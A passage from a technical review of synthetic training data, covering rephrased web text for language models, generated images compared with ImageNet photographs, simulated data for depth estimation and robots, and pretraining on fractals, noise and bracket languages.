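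Niklaus and colleagues also varied the share of SmolLM2's rewrites from 10% to 90%. The average score rose from 15.1 to 16.8 at a share of 60%, then stayed at 16.7 or 16.8. They put the best range at 60% to 80%, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend.

Educational pages alone had scored 11.82, so making rewrites a tenth of the training data produced about two thirds of the total gain. Because these rewrites were made from the same kind of pages as the rest of the data, they are unlikely to have added many facts, but they could well have been enough to teach the model what a question and its answer look like.

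The two teams used different source text and different generators, but the difference in measures probably matters most. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models on educational web pages mixed with FinePhrase rewrites and evaluated the same models on several measures. As compute grows, their fitted formula puts the best share of rewrites at 32% for predicting general text, 77% for predicting the answers to benchmark questions and 100% for mathematics and code. A team that measures loss on general text should therefore find a best share near 30%, and a team that uses question benchmarks should find a much higher one.

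The part of their formula that depends on the share of rewrites, R, is

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

Roberts and colleagues derive it as an approximation to the KL divergence between the training mixture and the test text. One way to read it is to imagine that the test contains two kinds of material, with weights λₙ and λₛ. Web pages supply the first kind at full strength, and rewrites supply it at a fraction ρₙ of that strength. For the second kind the roles are reversed, with a fraction ρₛ. Each logarithm then contains the amount of one kind in the mixture. In the simplest case, where both fractions are zero, the loss is lowest at

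R = λₛ / (λₙ + λₛ)

The best share of rewrites is then just the share of the test that resembles rewrites.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to small models and used it to predict the loss of a model with 22 billion weights, which took 33 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The prediction was within 1.1% of the actual loss. Trained on 32% rewrites, this model had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte on general text, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained on web pages alone. A third of the improvement came from computer code, which the generator's training data covered much better than the educational pages did. On two samples of C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the rewrites raised the loss very slightly.

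Roberts and colleagues estimate that the best share of rewrites for general text rises with compute, from under 10% for the smallest budget to 32% for the largest. They count the compute spent on generating the rewrites, which shrinks relative to training compute as the trained model gets bigger. Since E(R) does not depend on the model's size, this relative decrease must account for the whole rise. Their formula has no term for a change in tolerance, so the rise does not contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate less synthetic text.

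### Where the improvement comes from

Larger generators mostly do not produce much better training data, which is evidence against the idea that rephrased text helps only because the generator adds knowledge that the web pages lack. In Niklaus and colleagues' main comparison, a model trained on maths problems from the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights scored 15.31, and one trained on problems from the version with 27 billion scored 14.76. Kang and colleagues found that a Llama 3 generator with 8 billion weights was better than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion and sometimes worse.

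Roberts and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training a generator only on 5 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuning it on 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. They used the generator to rewrite the web text and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion weights, this model beat the best one trained only on the original text, which began to overfit after about three passes. The rewrites could contain no information beyond what was in the web text and the 1,000 examples, so their advantage must come mostly from presenting the same information in forms that are easier to learn from. This fits Finzi and colleagues' argument that computation can help a learner with limited resources.

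Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, report some of the largest gains from rephrasing. A model with 8 billion weights needed 23.2 billion tokens of their data, BeyondWeb, to match the benchmark scores it reached with 180 billion tokens of web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The pages they rephrased came from a collection that was better filtered than this web text, so filtering probably explains part of the speed-up. Training on BeyondWeb was also 2.7 times as fast as training on Nemotron-Synth, a strong public collection of rephrased text. The researchers work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation and, as Niklaus and colleagues note, has not released the data.

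Their smaller experiments give more evidence about the cause. In one, half the training data was real text and half was Llama 3.1's continuations of real text in the same style. The model scored 46.2%, the same as a model trained on an equal total amount of real text. Training on the real half twice gave 45.5%. The large gain, to 50.4%, came from BeyondWeb, whose text deliberately differed from the web. Of all the generated text in these studies, the continuations come closest to an attempt to imitate natural text, but they only matched its score, even though Llama 3.1 had learned from far more text than the models in the experiment.

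Changing the proportions of natural text can help in the same way. Conversations and question-and-answer pages make up less than 4% of the web collection that Maini and colleagues studied. Raising that share to 50%, using only real pages, lifted the average score from 43.2% to 44.1%. K2 Horizon's developers explicitly aim to depart from natural data. Nearly 17% of their corpus is worked problems with the reasoning written out in detail that people seldom publish.

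The measured quality of generated text depends heavily on the test. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus that its developers generated from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million weights could answer questions after training on SYNTH, without post-training. The same model trained on web data gave no valid answers until after post-training, and even then scored more than ten points lower. But when Niklaus and colleagues tested SYNTH on their own benchmarks, it scored 10.03, compared with 13.77 for DCLM.

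### Predicting what web text would teach

The differences between the rewrites and natural web text make the rewrites better for training but unreliable for predicting what a model would learn from the web. Among Roberts and colleagues' largest models, the one trained only on rewrites had a loss of 0.80 bits per byte on mathematics and 0.53 on code, compared with 1.33 and 1.04 for the one trained only on natural educational pages. A researcher who used the rewrites to predict the losses from training on the natural pages would have predicted values 40% too low for mathematics and nearly 50% too low for code.

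A wrong level would matter less if synthetic data still ranked algorithms correctly. These studies provide little evidence on that, because each team used one basic architecture in its main experiments and varied the data. They also varied model size, and the benefit of a larger model depended on the type of text. Kang and colleagues predict from their curves that models trained on rephrased text alone gain less from additional size than models trained on web text. *K2-Horizon* reports that mathematics and assistant-style examples help small models quickly but then saturate, while web text becomes more useful as models grow. Someone who used such data to decide whether a larger model was worth its cost would probably underestimate the benefit.

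Smooth learning curves on generated text do not solve this problem. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, generated mathematics questions and answers from web documents and used them to continue the training of existing Llama models. They fitted the error rate with the formula

error = B/(Dₗ + D^β) + E

where Dₗ stands for what the model had already learned in pretraining. Curves fitted to smaller amounts of data accurately predicted the error of the 8-billion-weight model after 4.5 billion tokens, which was 28.7%. Qin and colleagues project that the gains will shrink after about 300 billion tokens, nearly 70 times as many as they used. The forecast concerns more questions from the same generator, and a researcher could not use it to work out how much more web text would help.

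Each rewrite follows a human document, so rephrased text roughly preserves the web's range of subjects, which a forecaster needs, even though the style changes. But anyone who has those documents can run the experiment on them directly. Generating text from topic prompts would reduce the need for human documents, but the proportions of subjects would then depend on the list of topics and the generator's tendencies. Such text has also tended to be weaker training material. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of existing data sets, Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts that a model wrote from prompts, scored 10.33, while two collections of rephrased web pages scored about 13.5.

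## Image generators in place of photographs

Researchers can test generated data more directly with images than with text, including whether it ranks architectures correctly, which the text experiments left open. They can train one copy of a classifier on photographs and another on generated pictures, then test both on photographs not used in training. These experiments usually use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for testing.

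### Replacing every training photograph

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, used this comparison to evaluate image generators. They replaced each ImageNet training photograph with a generated picture of the same category, trained a standard network called ResNet-50 on the generated pictures, and tested it on real photographs. The network's accuracy is the generator's Classification Accuracy Score.

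One of the generators was BigGAN-deep, whose pictures looked nearly photorealistic. ResNet-50 correctly labeled 73.1% of the test photographs after training on real photographs, but only 42.7% after training on BigGAN-deep's pictures. The same network correctly labeled 54.8% after training on pictures from VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator that scored much worse on the usual measures of image quality.

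The losses varied widely by category. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's pictures did not recognise a single balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula in the test set. For six other categories, including red foxes and strawberries, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on photographs.

BigGAN-deep makes each picture from a list of random numbers, and a setting called truncation discards unusual values. At the strictest setting Ravuri and Vinyals tried, the pictures had an Inception Score of 339, compared with 332 for real photographs. This score rewards pictures that another classifier can label with high confidence. But a network trained on these pictures was right only 5.1% of the time, because the pictures within each category were too similar. The best classifier was right 42.7% of the time, and it was trained on pictures from a looser setting, which had an Inception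 Score of only 109.

FID, a measure of the distance between sets of images, which Yi and colleagues used to track their digit generator, was no more reliable for choosing a stand-in for photographs. VQ-VAE-2 can compress a photograph and reconstruct it almost perfectly, and a classifier trained on such reconstructions reached 69.9% accuracy. Yet by FID, the reconstructions were further from the real photographs than a set of BigGAN-deep images, and a classifier trained on those images reached only 39.1%.

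A high Classification Accuracy Score does not prove that a generator has the right distribution either. A generator that memorised its training photographs would get the same score as the photographs. Even a generator with the wrong proportions can score well, because a classifier only has to learn the probability of a label y given a picture x, which by Bayes' rule is

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

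Suppose every category has the same share of night-time photographs, and a generator makes night-time pictures half as often as it should. For any night-time picture, P(x | y) and P(x) are both half their natural values, so their ratio does not change. With enough training data, a classifier could learn the right labels from this generator, but the generator's pictures would understate how common night-time photographs are.

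### Adding generated pictures to photographs

By 2023 the gap had narrowed. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, on the ImageNet training photographs. In the same test, a ResNet-50 trained on its pictures reached 69.2% accuracy, about four points below one trained on real photographs. The gap was wider for networks trained with better methods. Across 12 combinations of network and image size, accuracy was 6.2 to 8.4 points lower with generated pictures alone than with real photographs.

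Adding 1.2 million generated pictures to the real training set improved all 12, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. When Ravuri and Vinyals tried this with older generators, the largest gain was about 0.2 points, and most of the additions made the results worse.

Larger additions of generated pictures were less successful at high resolution. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.4% on photographs alone to 78.1% with equal numbers of photographs and generated pictures. It fell back to 76.3% when generated pictures outnumbered photographs four to one, and to 73.7% at nine to one. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula for mixtures, the lasting error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so raising that share from a half to nine tenths would more than triple the error. The formula describes linear regression, but Azizi and colleagues also suspect a bias in the generator. With pictures of 64 by 64 pixels,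 accuracy kept rising up to nine to one. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small photographs contain less information, which leaves more for generated ones to add.

The gains are consistent with the data processing inequality because Imagen was trained on a large collection of captioned images before it was trained on ImageNet. Its pictures could therefore contain information from photographs that were not in the classifiers' training data. Azizi and colleagues did not test whether adding some of those photographs directly would have worked better.

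### How accuracy grows with more pictures

Even if a model trained on generated pictures is less accurate than one trained on the same number of photographs, this might not matter, because a generator can produce far more pictures than there are labelled photographs. Fan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), using up to 64 million generated pictures, and fitted scaling exponents to the learning curves.

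The team first compared 54 ways of generating 1.3 million pictures. The simplest method with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available generator, was to use the category name as the prompt. A classifier trained on these pictures reached only 31.2% accuracy at a high guidance scale, which makes a generator follow its prompt closely at the expense of variety. Lowering the scale raised accuracy to 47.8%. Adding captions that another model had written for ImageNet's own training photographs raised it to 55.0%, so the best prompts relied on natural data.

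Fan and colleagues also tested the classifiers on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that resembles the original test set. The table gives the percentage that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Imagen | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 36.3 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| 250,000 | 45.1 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 55.7 | 42.4 | 36.7 |
| 1 million | 66.7 | 51.1 | 45.3 |
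| 4 million | – | 57.6 | 52.7 |
| 8 million | – | 58.7 | 54.2 |
| 64 million | – | – | 55.0 |

A classifier trained on half a million photographs was slightly better than one trained on 64 million pictures from Stable Diffusion. Results with generated pictures were also a poor guide to how much adding photographs would help. Going from 125,000 to a million photographs raised accuracy by 30 points, but the same increase in generated pictures raised it by only 22 or 23. Accuracy levelled off beyond four million generated pictures. Fan and colleagues think the classifier was too small to benefit from more, and a larger one levelled off somewhat later.

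They trace most of the shortfall to categories that the generators could not draw correctly, such as tiger cats and vine snakes. In a few categories, such as bighorn sheep and spotlights, classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion's pictures did better than those trained on photographs, even with fewer than a million pictures in total. The scaling exponent for a category was higher when an existing classifier could easily recognise the generated pictures, but it was almost unrelated to how varied those pictures were.

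Classifiers trained on generated pictures also did better on test images unlike the training photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories. A classifier trained on a million photographs scored 40.3% on this test, while one trained on a million Stable Diffusion pictures made with 80 prompt templates scored 52.9%, probably because some of the templates specify drawings, sculptures and the like. This helps anyone who wants a classifier that can recognise art. But a researcher who used the generated pictures to predict how well a network trained on photographs would recognise art would have overestimated its score by more than 12 points.

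The disadvantage was smaller for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Fan and colleagues took captions from the web and trained models on the original images, on pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions, or on both. With 371 million captions, models trained on generated pictures reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as with 64 million real images and well below the 66.8% reached with 371 million real images. Using both helped most when data was scarce. With one million captions, accuracy was 3.8% for real images alone and 9.4% for the combination. With 371 million, the combination had no advantage.

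### Going back to the generator's own training images

Some studies had nevertheless reported that models trained on generated pictures could beat models trained on the much larger collection of real images used to train the generator. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the pictures in these comparisons differed in subject matter as well as in being real or generated. The earlier studies had generated pictures specifically for the categories in the test, while the real images covered everything on the web. A fair comparison would use real images selected for the same categories.

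This was possible because Stable Diffusion was trained on a public dataset, LAION-2B, which contains about two billion captioned web images. For each of five recognition tasks, Geng and colleagues searched LAION-2B for images whose captions contained a category name, or for images and captions close to it in meaning. They also generated pictures of the same categories with Stable Diffusion. They kept the 30% of each set that best matched its labels according to a scoring model, then used each filtered set to fine-tune a CLIP model that had also been trained on LAION-2B.

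The retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on every task. The largest difference was in telling types of aircraft apart. The original model was right 64.9% of the time, which rose to 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved images. Matching 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones. On ImageNet, the generated images sometimes made the model worse. Using other versions of Stable Diffusion or other prompts did not change the outcome.

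For the aircraft figures above, the team trained a new final layer on real labelled photographs from the task before testing. Without this step, the two models were no longer equal: the one trained on 500,000 generated images scored 28.9%, and the one trained on 15,000 retrieved images scored 39.5%. The network seems to have learned from the generated images what aircraft look like in general, but much less about how to tell the types apart. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew the wrong arrangement.

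To separate errors of this kind from blur and other surface flaws, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved images and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which kept the content of the photographs but introduced the generator's flaws. Training on even slightly altered images lowered accuracy on aircraft, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed until the noise was fairly strong. Heavily altered aircraft photographs were still better training data than pictures generated from scratch. Both kinds of error therefore make the training data worse, and sharper pictures alone would not close the gap.

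Filtering did not catch these errors. On average, the scoring model rated the generated pictures that passed the filter at least as highly as the real ones. It gave high scores to pictures of flutes that look obviously wrong to a person. A filter that checks only whether a picture roughly fits its label will pass an A320 drawn with four engines, though the real aircraft has two.

Adding generated pictures to the full set of retrieved aircraft images lowered accuracy, whereas Azizi and colleagues had found that adding them to ImageNet raised it. The difference probably arose because Azizi and colleagues' generator, Imagen, had been trained on a large collection of images that were not available to their classifiers. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the generator and the classifier had both been trained on images from LAION-2B, and the classifier's training set already contained the most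 relevant ones, so generated pictures could add little except mistakes.

The comparison covers only one family of generators, since no other modern text-to-image model had public training data at the time. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen both date from 2022, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about newer generators. The method matters more than the numbers because it applies to any stand-in fitted to natural data. People who have the original data should compare the stand-in with a well-chosen part of it. When the original data is unavailable, perhaps because it is private, a generator may be the only way to benefit from it.

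### Choosing between networks

Azizi and colleagues trained 12 combinations of network and image size once on photographs alone and once on generated pictures alone. They did not examine whether the combinations rank in the same order under both kinds of training, but their results can be used to check this across 66 pairs of combinations.

Accuracy on generated pictures put the two models in the same order as accuracy on photographs in 58 of the 66 pairs. All eight mistakes were among the 20 pairs whose accuracy on photographs differed by 1.3 points or less. The order was therefore correct for only 12 of these 20 close pairs, which is little better than chance. For example, ResNet-RS-50, a revised version of ResNet-50 with newer training methods, beat the larger ResNet-101 by about one point on photographs but lost to it by 0.6 points on generated pictures.

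Some of the closest pairs may differ only by chance, since accuracy varies by around 0.2 points between runs of the same network. The count also favours the generator, which was trained on every photograph in the ImageNet training set. This stand-in would have been almost useless to a researcher looking for improvements of a point or less, though it could still have ruled out clearly worse designs.

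### Six million pictures from 50,000 photographs

Generated data has been more useful for a question that no existing set of photographs could answer. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, wanted to know why networks that see the same few images again and again still do well on new ones. Their approach was to compare two training runs with the same network, settings and number of steps. One run reuses a fixed set of images, and the other gets new images at every step. The test error of the first can then be written as

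error with reused images = error with fresh images + gap

If the gap is small, explaining why a network generalises from limited data comes down to explaining how fast it learns from unlimited data. The paper calls the two runs the "Real World" and the "Ideal World", but the names don't refer to where the images come from.

Nakkiran and colleagues wanted to compare training on fresh images with training on reused ones, using CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. It has only 50,000 training photographs, and networks typically pass over them about 100 times, so the run with fresh images would need five million. They therefore drew six million pictures from a diffusion model that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10, and labeled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. They called the result CIFAR-5m, kept five million pictures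 for training and used the rest for testing. Theorists later used the same pictures to test predicted learning curves.

Both runs used CIFAR-5m. In the first, each network made 100 passes over 50,000 of the pictures, and in the second it made one pass over five million. The error was one minus the probability that a network gave to the correct label. The two runs ended with similar error for a wide range of networks, even though the second used 100 times as many different pictures. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, the two runs' results were often within 3% of each other.

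Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, generalise better from limited images than fully connected networks. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that could represent everything the first could. The convolutional network learned much faster from fresh pictures, and this difference accounted for nearly all of its advantage with reused ones. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that gradient descent steers a convolutional network towards better solutions among the many that fit the training data.

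They examined data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping training images) in the same way. For ResNet-18, it made little difference when the pictures were fresh. When pictures were reused, augmentation made the network take longer to fit its training set, so the network could keep improving for longer.

The agreement between the runs has limits. The gap was larger with small training sets and without augmentation, and the runs are comparable only until the first has almost perfectly fitted its training pictures. The usual test loss also differed greatly between them, because a network that has fitted a fixed set of pictures becomes overconfident, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

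### Checking CIFAR-5m against photographs

To see how closely the generated pictures resembled the originals, Nakkiran and colleagues trained two networks on 50,000 examples from each source and tested them on both.

| Network | Training pictures | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
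| WideResNet | CIFAR-5m | 8.8% | 9.7% |

Training on generated pictures more than doubled the error on photographs. No network got below 9% error on the generated test pictures, probably because some of them are ambiguous or mislabeled. WideResNet was better than ResNet-18 in every column, so the ranking stayed the same, but its advantage shrank from 36% fewer errors when trained and tested on photographs to 8% fewer when trained and tested on generated pictures. Two networks are too few to establish that generated pictures preserve rankings in general, and these two also used different augmentation.

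CIFAR-5m could still be used to answer the main question because both training runs used its pictures. If a tenth of the pictures are ambiguous, both runs are affected, and most of the effect cancels when we compare them. Missing rare cases would not cancel in this way, because they would affect one run more than the other. If the diffusion model left out many unusual cats, five million of its pictures would contain fewer new kinds of cat than five million photographs. Fresh pictures would then add less, and the gap between the runs would look smaller than it would with photographs. This error would favour the paper's conclusion, and testing on CIFAR-10 does not measure it.

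Nakkiran and colleagues addressed this with an experiment on photographs. They merged ImageNet's categories of hunting dogs and birds into a simple task with two labels and 155,000 photographs. One run made 120 passes over 10,000 of them, while the other made fewer than eight passes over the full set, with random crops and flips to make the repeats less alike. The two runs again ended with similar errors for a variety of networks. This makes it less likely that the result on CIFAR-5m came from the generator, but telling dogs from birds is easy. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of the photographs was already right 95% of the time, which left few rare cases to learn from the other 145,000.

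## Data made from rules: simulators, fractals and formal languages

The image generators in the last experiments had all learned from photographs, so their pictures could contain nothing beyond those photographs and their designers' assumptions. A simulator avoids this limit because people write its rules from knowledge that did not come from the training sample. In terms of the data processing inequality, the rules are an additional source of information about the world. For example, a graphics engine can correctly draw a glass vase in front of a mirror even if no one has ever photographed that arrangement.

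### What the rules leave open

Let s be a scene, meaning a full description of the objects, lights and camera, and let x be the picture it produces. The probability of a picture is then

P(x) = Σ P(s) P(x | s)

where the sum runs over all possible scenes. Optics and geometry supply P(x | s), how a given scene looks, and they do it very well. They also supply exact labels, since the computer placed every object and therefore has its position on record. But P(s), how often each scene occurs, is a fact about the world that no law of optics contains.

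Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, list what a designer has to choose when simulating a robot at work, including the tasks and the movements that solve them, the rooms and their lighting, the kinds of object, where everything starts, where the cameras are, friction, mass and the robot's controller settings. Even the physics is only partly known, because the equations of motion hold everywhere but the friction of a particular worktop has to be measured.

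### Exact labels for depth

Natural labels are poor for estimating depth from a single picture. Depth sensors misread glass, methods that compare two cameras' views fail on blank walls, and methods that combine several photographs fail when something moves. In *Depth Anything V2*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced all their labelled photographs with 595,000 rendered images, in which the depth of every object is exactly right.

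They first trained a large network, the teacher, on the rendered images alone. Its mistakes included placing clouds too close and putting a person's head and body at different distances, because the rendered scenes had few kinds of sky and no people. The team then had the teacher estimate depth in 62 million unlabelled photographs, and trained smaller networks on those estimates. In their test, a network must pick which of two marked points in a photograph is closer, so guessing would score 50%.

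| Size of network | Rendered images only | Rendered images and photographs | Photographs only, with the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.8% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Base | 92.9% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Large | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

Adding the photographs cut the small network's error rate from 10.2% to 5.9%, and leaving the rendered images out of this last stage lowered it further, to 4.7%. The simulator's contribution was the labels. In a separate comparison on one set of photographs, a network scored 80.2% when trained with the set's own labels and 89.7% when trained with the teacher's.

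The range of scenes came from natural data, both in the last stage and earlier. The teacher started from DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained on a huge collection of photographs. Yang and colleagues tried four families of pretrained network, and only the largest DINOv2 model worked well on real pictures after training on rendered ones.

Exact labels help with training, but they can mislead someone trying to predict how a network trained on real data will perform. Networks trained on sensor readings learn the sensors' mistakes. On a test with transparent surfaces, the first version of Depth Anything, whose labelled images were real, scored 53.5%, while the second, whose labelled images were rendered, scored 83.6%. The versions differ in other ways too, but a prediction based on clean rendered labels would probably have been far too optimistic about how a network trained on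 sensor data would handle glass. A simulator would have to reproduce the sensors' errors as well as the scene to predict this.

### Robots trained on simulated, real and mixed data

Robot demonstrations are expensive because a person usually has to guide the robot through each one. Maddukuri and colleagues collected 50 real demonstrations for each of three kitchen tasks with a robot arm, and 20 for each of three tabletop tasks with a humanoid. They added two kinds of simulated data. One came from simulations built to resemble the tasks loosely, and the other from existing simulations of many other tasks. They then trained a policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, on the weighted loss

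total loss = α × loss on simulated data + (1 − α) × loss on real data

The weight α matters because simulated demonstrations far outnumber real ones. If training sampled uniformly from 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, less than 2% of the samples would be real. With a well-chosen α, adding both kinds of simulation raised average success on the real robots from 45.3% to 83.2%.

The physics engine checked what happened when the simulated robot moved, but the movements themselves were derived from human demonstrations. People first recorded dozens of demonstrations for each task, and software cut these into segments, moved the segments to fit new object positions and joined them up again. In the kitchen data set, this turned 50 human demonstrations per task into 3,000.

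*Real2Render2Real* (2025) compares generated, real and mixed data on one task, putting a mug on a coffee maker. It generates demonstrations with a renderer and does not simulate forces. π0-FAST, a large pretrained policy, succeeded in 73.3% of trials after training on 150 real demonstrations, 80.0% after 1,000 generated ones, and 73.3% after both. A diffusion policy went from 40.0% with a single source to 86.7% with both, so which policy did better depended on whether the training data was mixed. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 trials each. The diffusion policy's lead on the mixture would then be only two trials, which could be chance, but its own gain from mixing would be about seven, which is harder to dismiss.

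More simulated data does not help every policy. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) reports that increasing the simulated data from the same amount as the real data to five times as much raised a diffusion policy's success from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another. A policy called ACT never succeeded on either task, with any mixture or with real data alone, so the simulator can't be the only problem.

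Adding real data doesn't always help either. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better on the first of three tasks than policies trained on 100 real demonstrations plus either 400 or 800 simulated ones per task. Across all three tasks, the mixture with 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 53.3% of trials and the mixture with 400 in 46.7%, a difference of four trials in 60. *Zero-HLM* suggests that the remaining visual differences between simulated and real images may limit what a policy gains from training on both.

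### Covering the world without measuring it

Domain randomisation deals with an unknown P(s). For every simulated attempt, the designer draws the friction of the worktop from a wide range instead of guessing a single value, and does the same for masses, colours, lighting and camera positions. The policy has to succeed across the whole range, and the designer hopes that the real world lies inside it.

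A simple bound shows why this can work and when it stops working. Suppose the policy fails in a share F of all simulated attempts, and a share w of the simulated settings behave just like the real world. Failures in those settings can't outnumber all failures, so

real failure rate ≤ F / w

If F is 2% and w is 20%, the real failure rate is at most 10%. If two independent properties each have to fall in the right fifth of their range, w drops to 4% and the bound rises to 50%. With a third such property, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the failure rate. In practice a policy usually does better than the bound, because what it learns at one level of friction helps at nearby levels. But if the designer leaves something out, such as water drops on the lens, w is zero and the policy can cope only through luck or generalisation.

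Wider randomisation ranges make it more likely that the simulations include real-world conditions, but they leave the policy less practice with conditions like those. Maddukuri and colleagues point out that finding suitable ranges can take a lot of careful human work. Randomisation also doesn't reproduce how often each condition occurs in the real world. Training across a uniform range of lighting will prepare a policy for dusk, but the data contain no evidence about how often robots work at dusk, which a researcher would need to know to predict the policy's average performance.

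### Fractals, noise and dead leaves

Some researchers have dropped the attempt to depict the world at all. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, trained networks on fractals, patterns that repeat their own shape at smaller scales, as ferns and coastlines roughly do. To draw one, a computer starts with a point x, picks one of between two and eight transformations at random, and moves the point:

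x(next) = Aᵢ x + bᵢ

Here Aᵢ is a 2 × 2 matrix that rotates and stretches, and bᵢ is a shift. The computer marks the new position and repeats this about 200,000 times. A set of randomly chosen matrices, shifts and probabilities defines a category, and small changes to the numbers produce different pictures within it. The team discarded sets whose pictures were nearly empty. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell the categories apart, then fine-tuned it on photographs or, for the Omniglot test, on handwritten characters. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

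| First stage of training | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | VOC 2012 (everyday objects) | Omniglot (characters) | Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 58.9 | 1.1 | 49.9 | 76.1 |
| Fractals, 10,000 categories | 77.3 | 73.6 | 29.2 | 50.8 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 84.6 | 85.8 | 17.5 | 50.3 | – |

On CIFAR-100, pretraining on fractals gave two thirds of the benefit of pretraining on ImageNet's photographs, and on Omniglot it worked better than the photographs. It hurt performance on ImageNet itself, where the network had more than a million labelled photographs to learn from.

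Later versions used a newer type of network, the vision transformer, and came closer to matching pretraining on natural images. *FDIF* (2026) cites a result of 83.8% on ImageNet after pretraining on fractals. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images* (Nakamura, Kataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that 21,000 fractal images, one per category, prepared a network for ImageNet at least as well as 14 million photographs. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) used a single fractal image for pretraining. Its networks averaged 87.5% or 88.2% after fine-tuning on several data sets, compared with 88.5% for a standard method that used 1.28 million photographs.

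In these experiments, synthetic data replaced a great deal of natural data in the first stage of training, but every network then learned from natural images in the second. If one fractal works nearly as well as 1.28 million photographs, the test can't be measuring how closely the first-stage data match the statistics of photographs. It probably measures how well the first stage prepares the network to learn those statistics later.

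Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, used a stricter test. They trained a ResNet-50 on unlabelled pictures to recognise when two crops came from the same picture. They then froze the network and used ImageNet's labelled photographs to train only a final layer, which takes weighted sums of the network's outputs. Their simplest pictures were "dead leaves", made by dropping circles, triangles and rectangles of random sizes until they cover the canvas. These share some statistics with photographs, including how contrast is divided between coarse and fine detail. Other pictures came from an untrained image generator with random weights.

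| Pictures that trained the frozen network | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Best untrained generator | 38.1% |
| Mixture of four artificial sources | 40.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

The gap between artificial data and photographs is large when the network can't be trained further on photographs afterwards. Even networks trained on photographs of places, which were chosen for a different purpose, score more than 15 points higher than those trained on the best artificial mixture.

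Baradad and colleagues also used a smaller network to compare the effects of coverage and realism. Accuracy rose with coverage, the share of real pictures that resembled some artificial one (a correlation of 0.83), and fell with realism, the share of artificial pictures that resembled some real one (−0.67). Realism helped slightly among data sets with equal coverage, so the negative correlation mostly reflects a trade-off between the two. Scenes from game engines, for example, looked natural but lacked variety. The team describes its approach as an extreme form of domain randomisation, with pictures so varied that a photograph looks like just another sample.

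*Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) suggests that rule-made images don't teach a network which parts belong to the same object. It pairs a network trained only on such images with a searchable memory of real ones. Searches in this memory go wrong because the network represents parts of the same object very differently. Nothing in the rules links a wheel to a car door, so a network has to learn that connection from pictures of cars.

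### Brackets before English

Language models can also start with data made from rules. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models first on strings of brackets and then on web text. Their most effective bracket language has many types of bracket. Every opening bracket needs a closing one of the same type, but pairs may cross, as in ([)]. To predict the next symbol, a model must track which brackets are still open, however long ago they opened.

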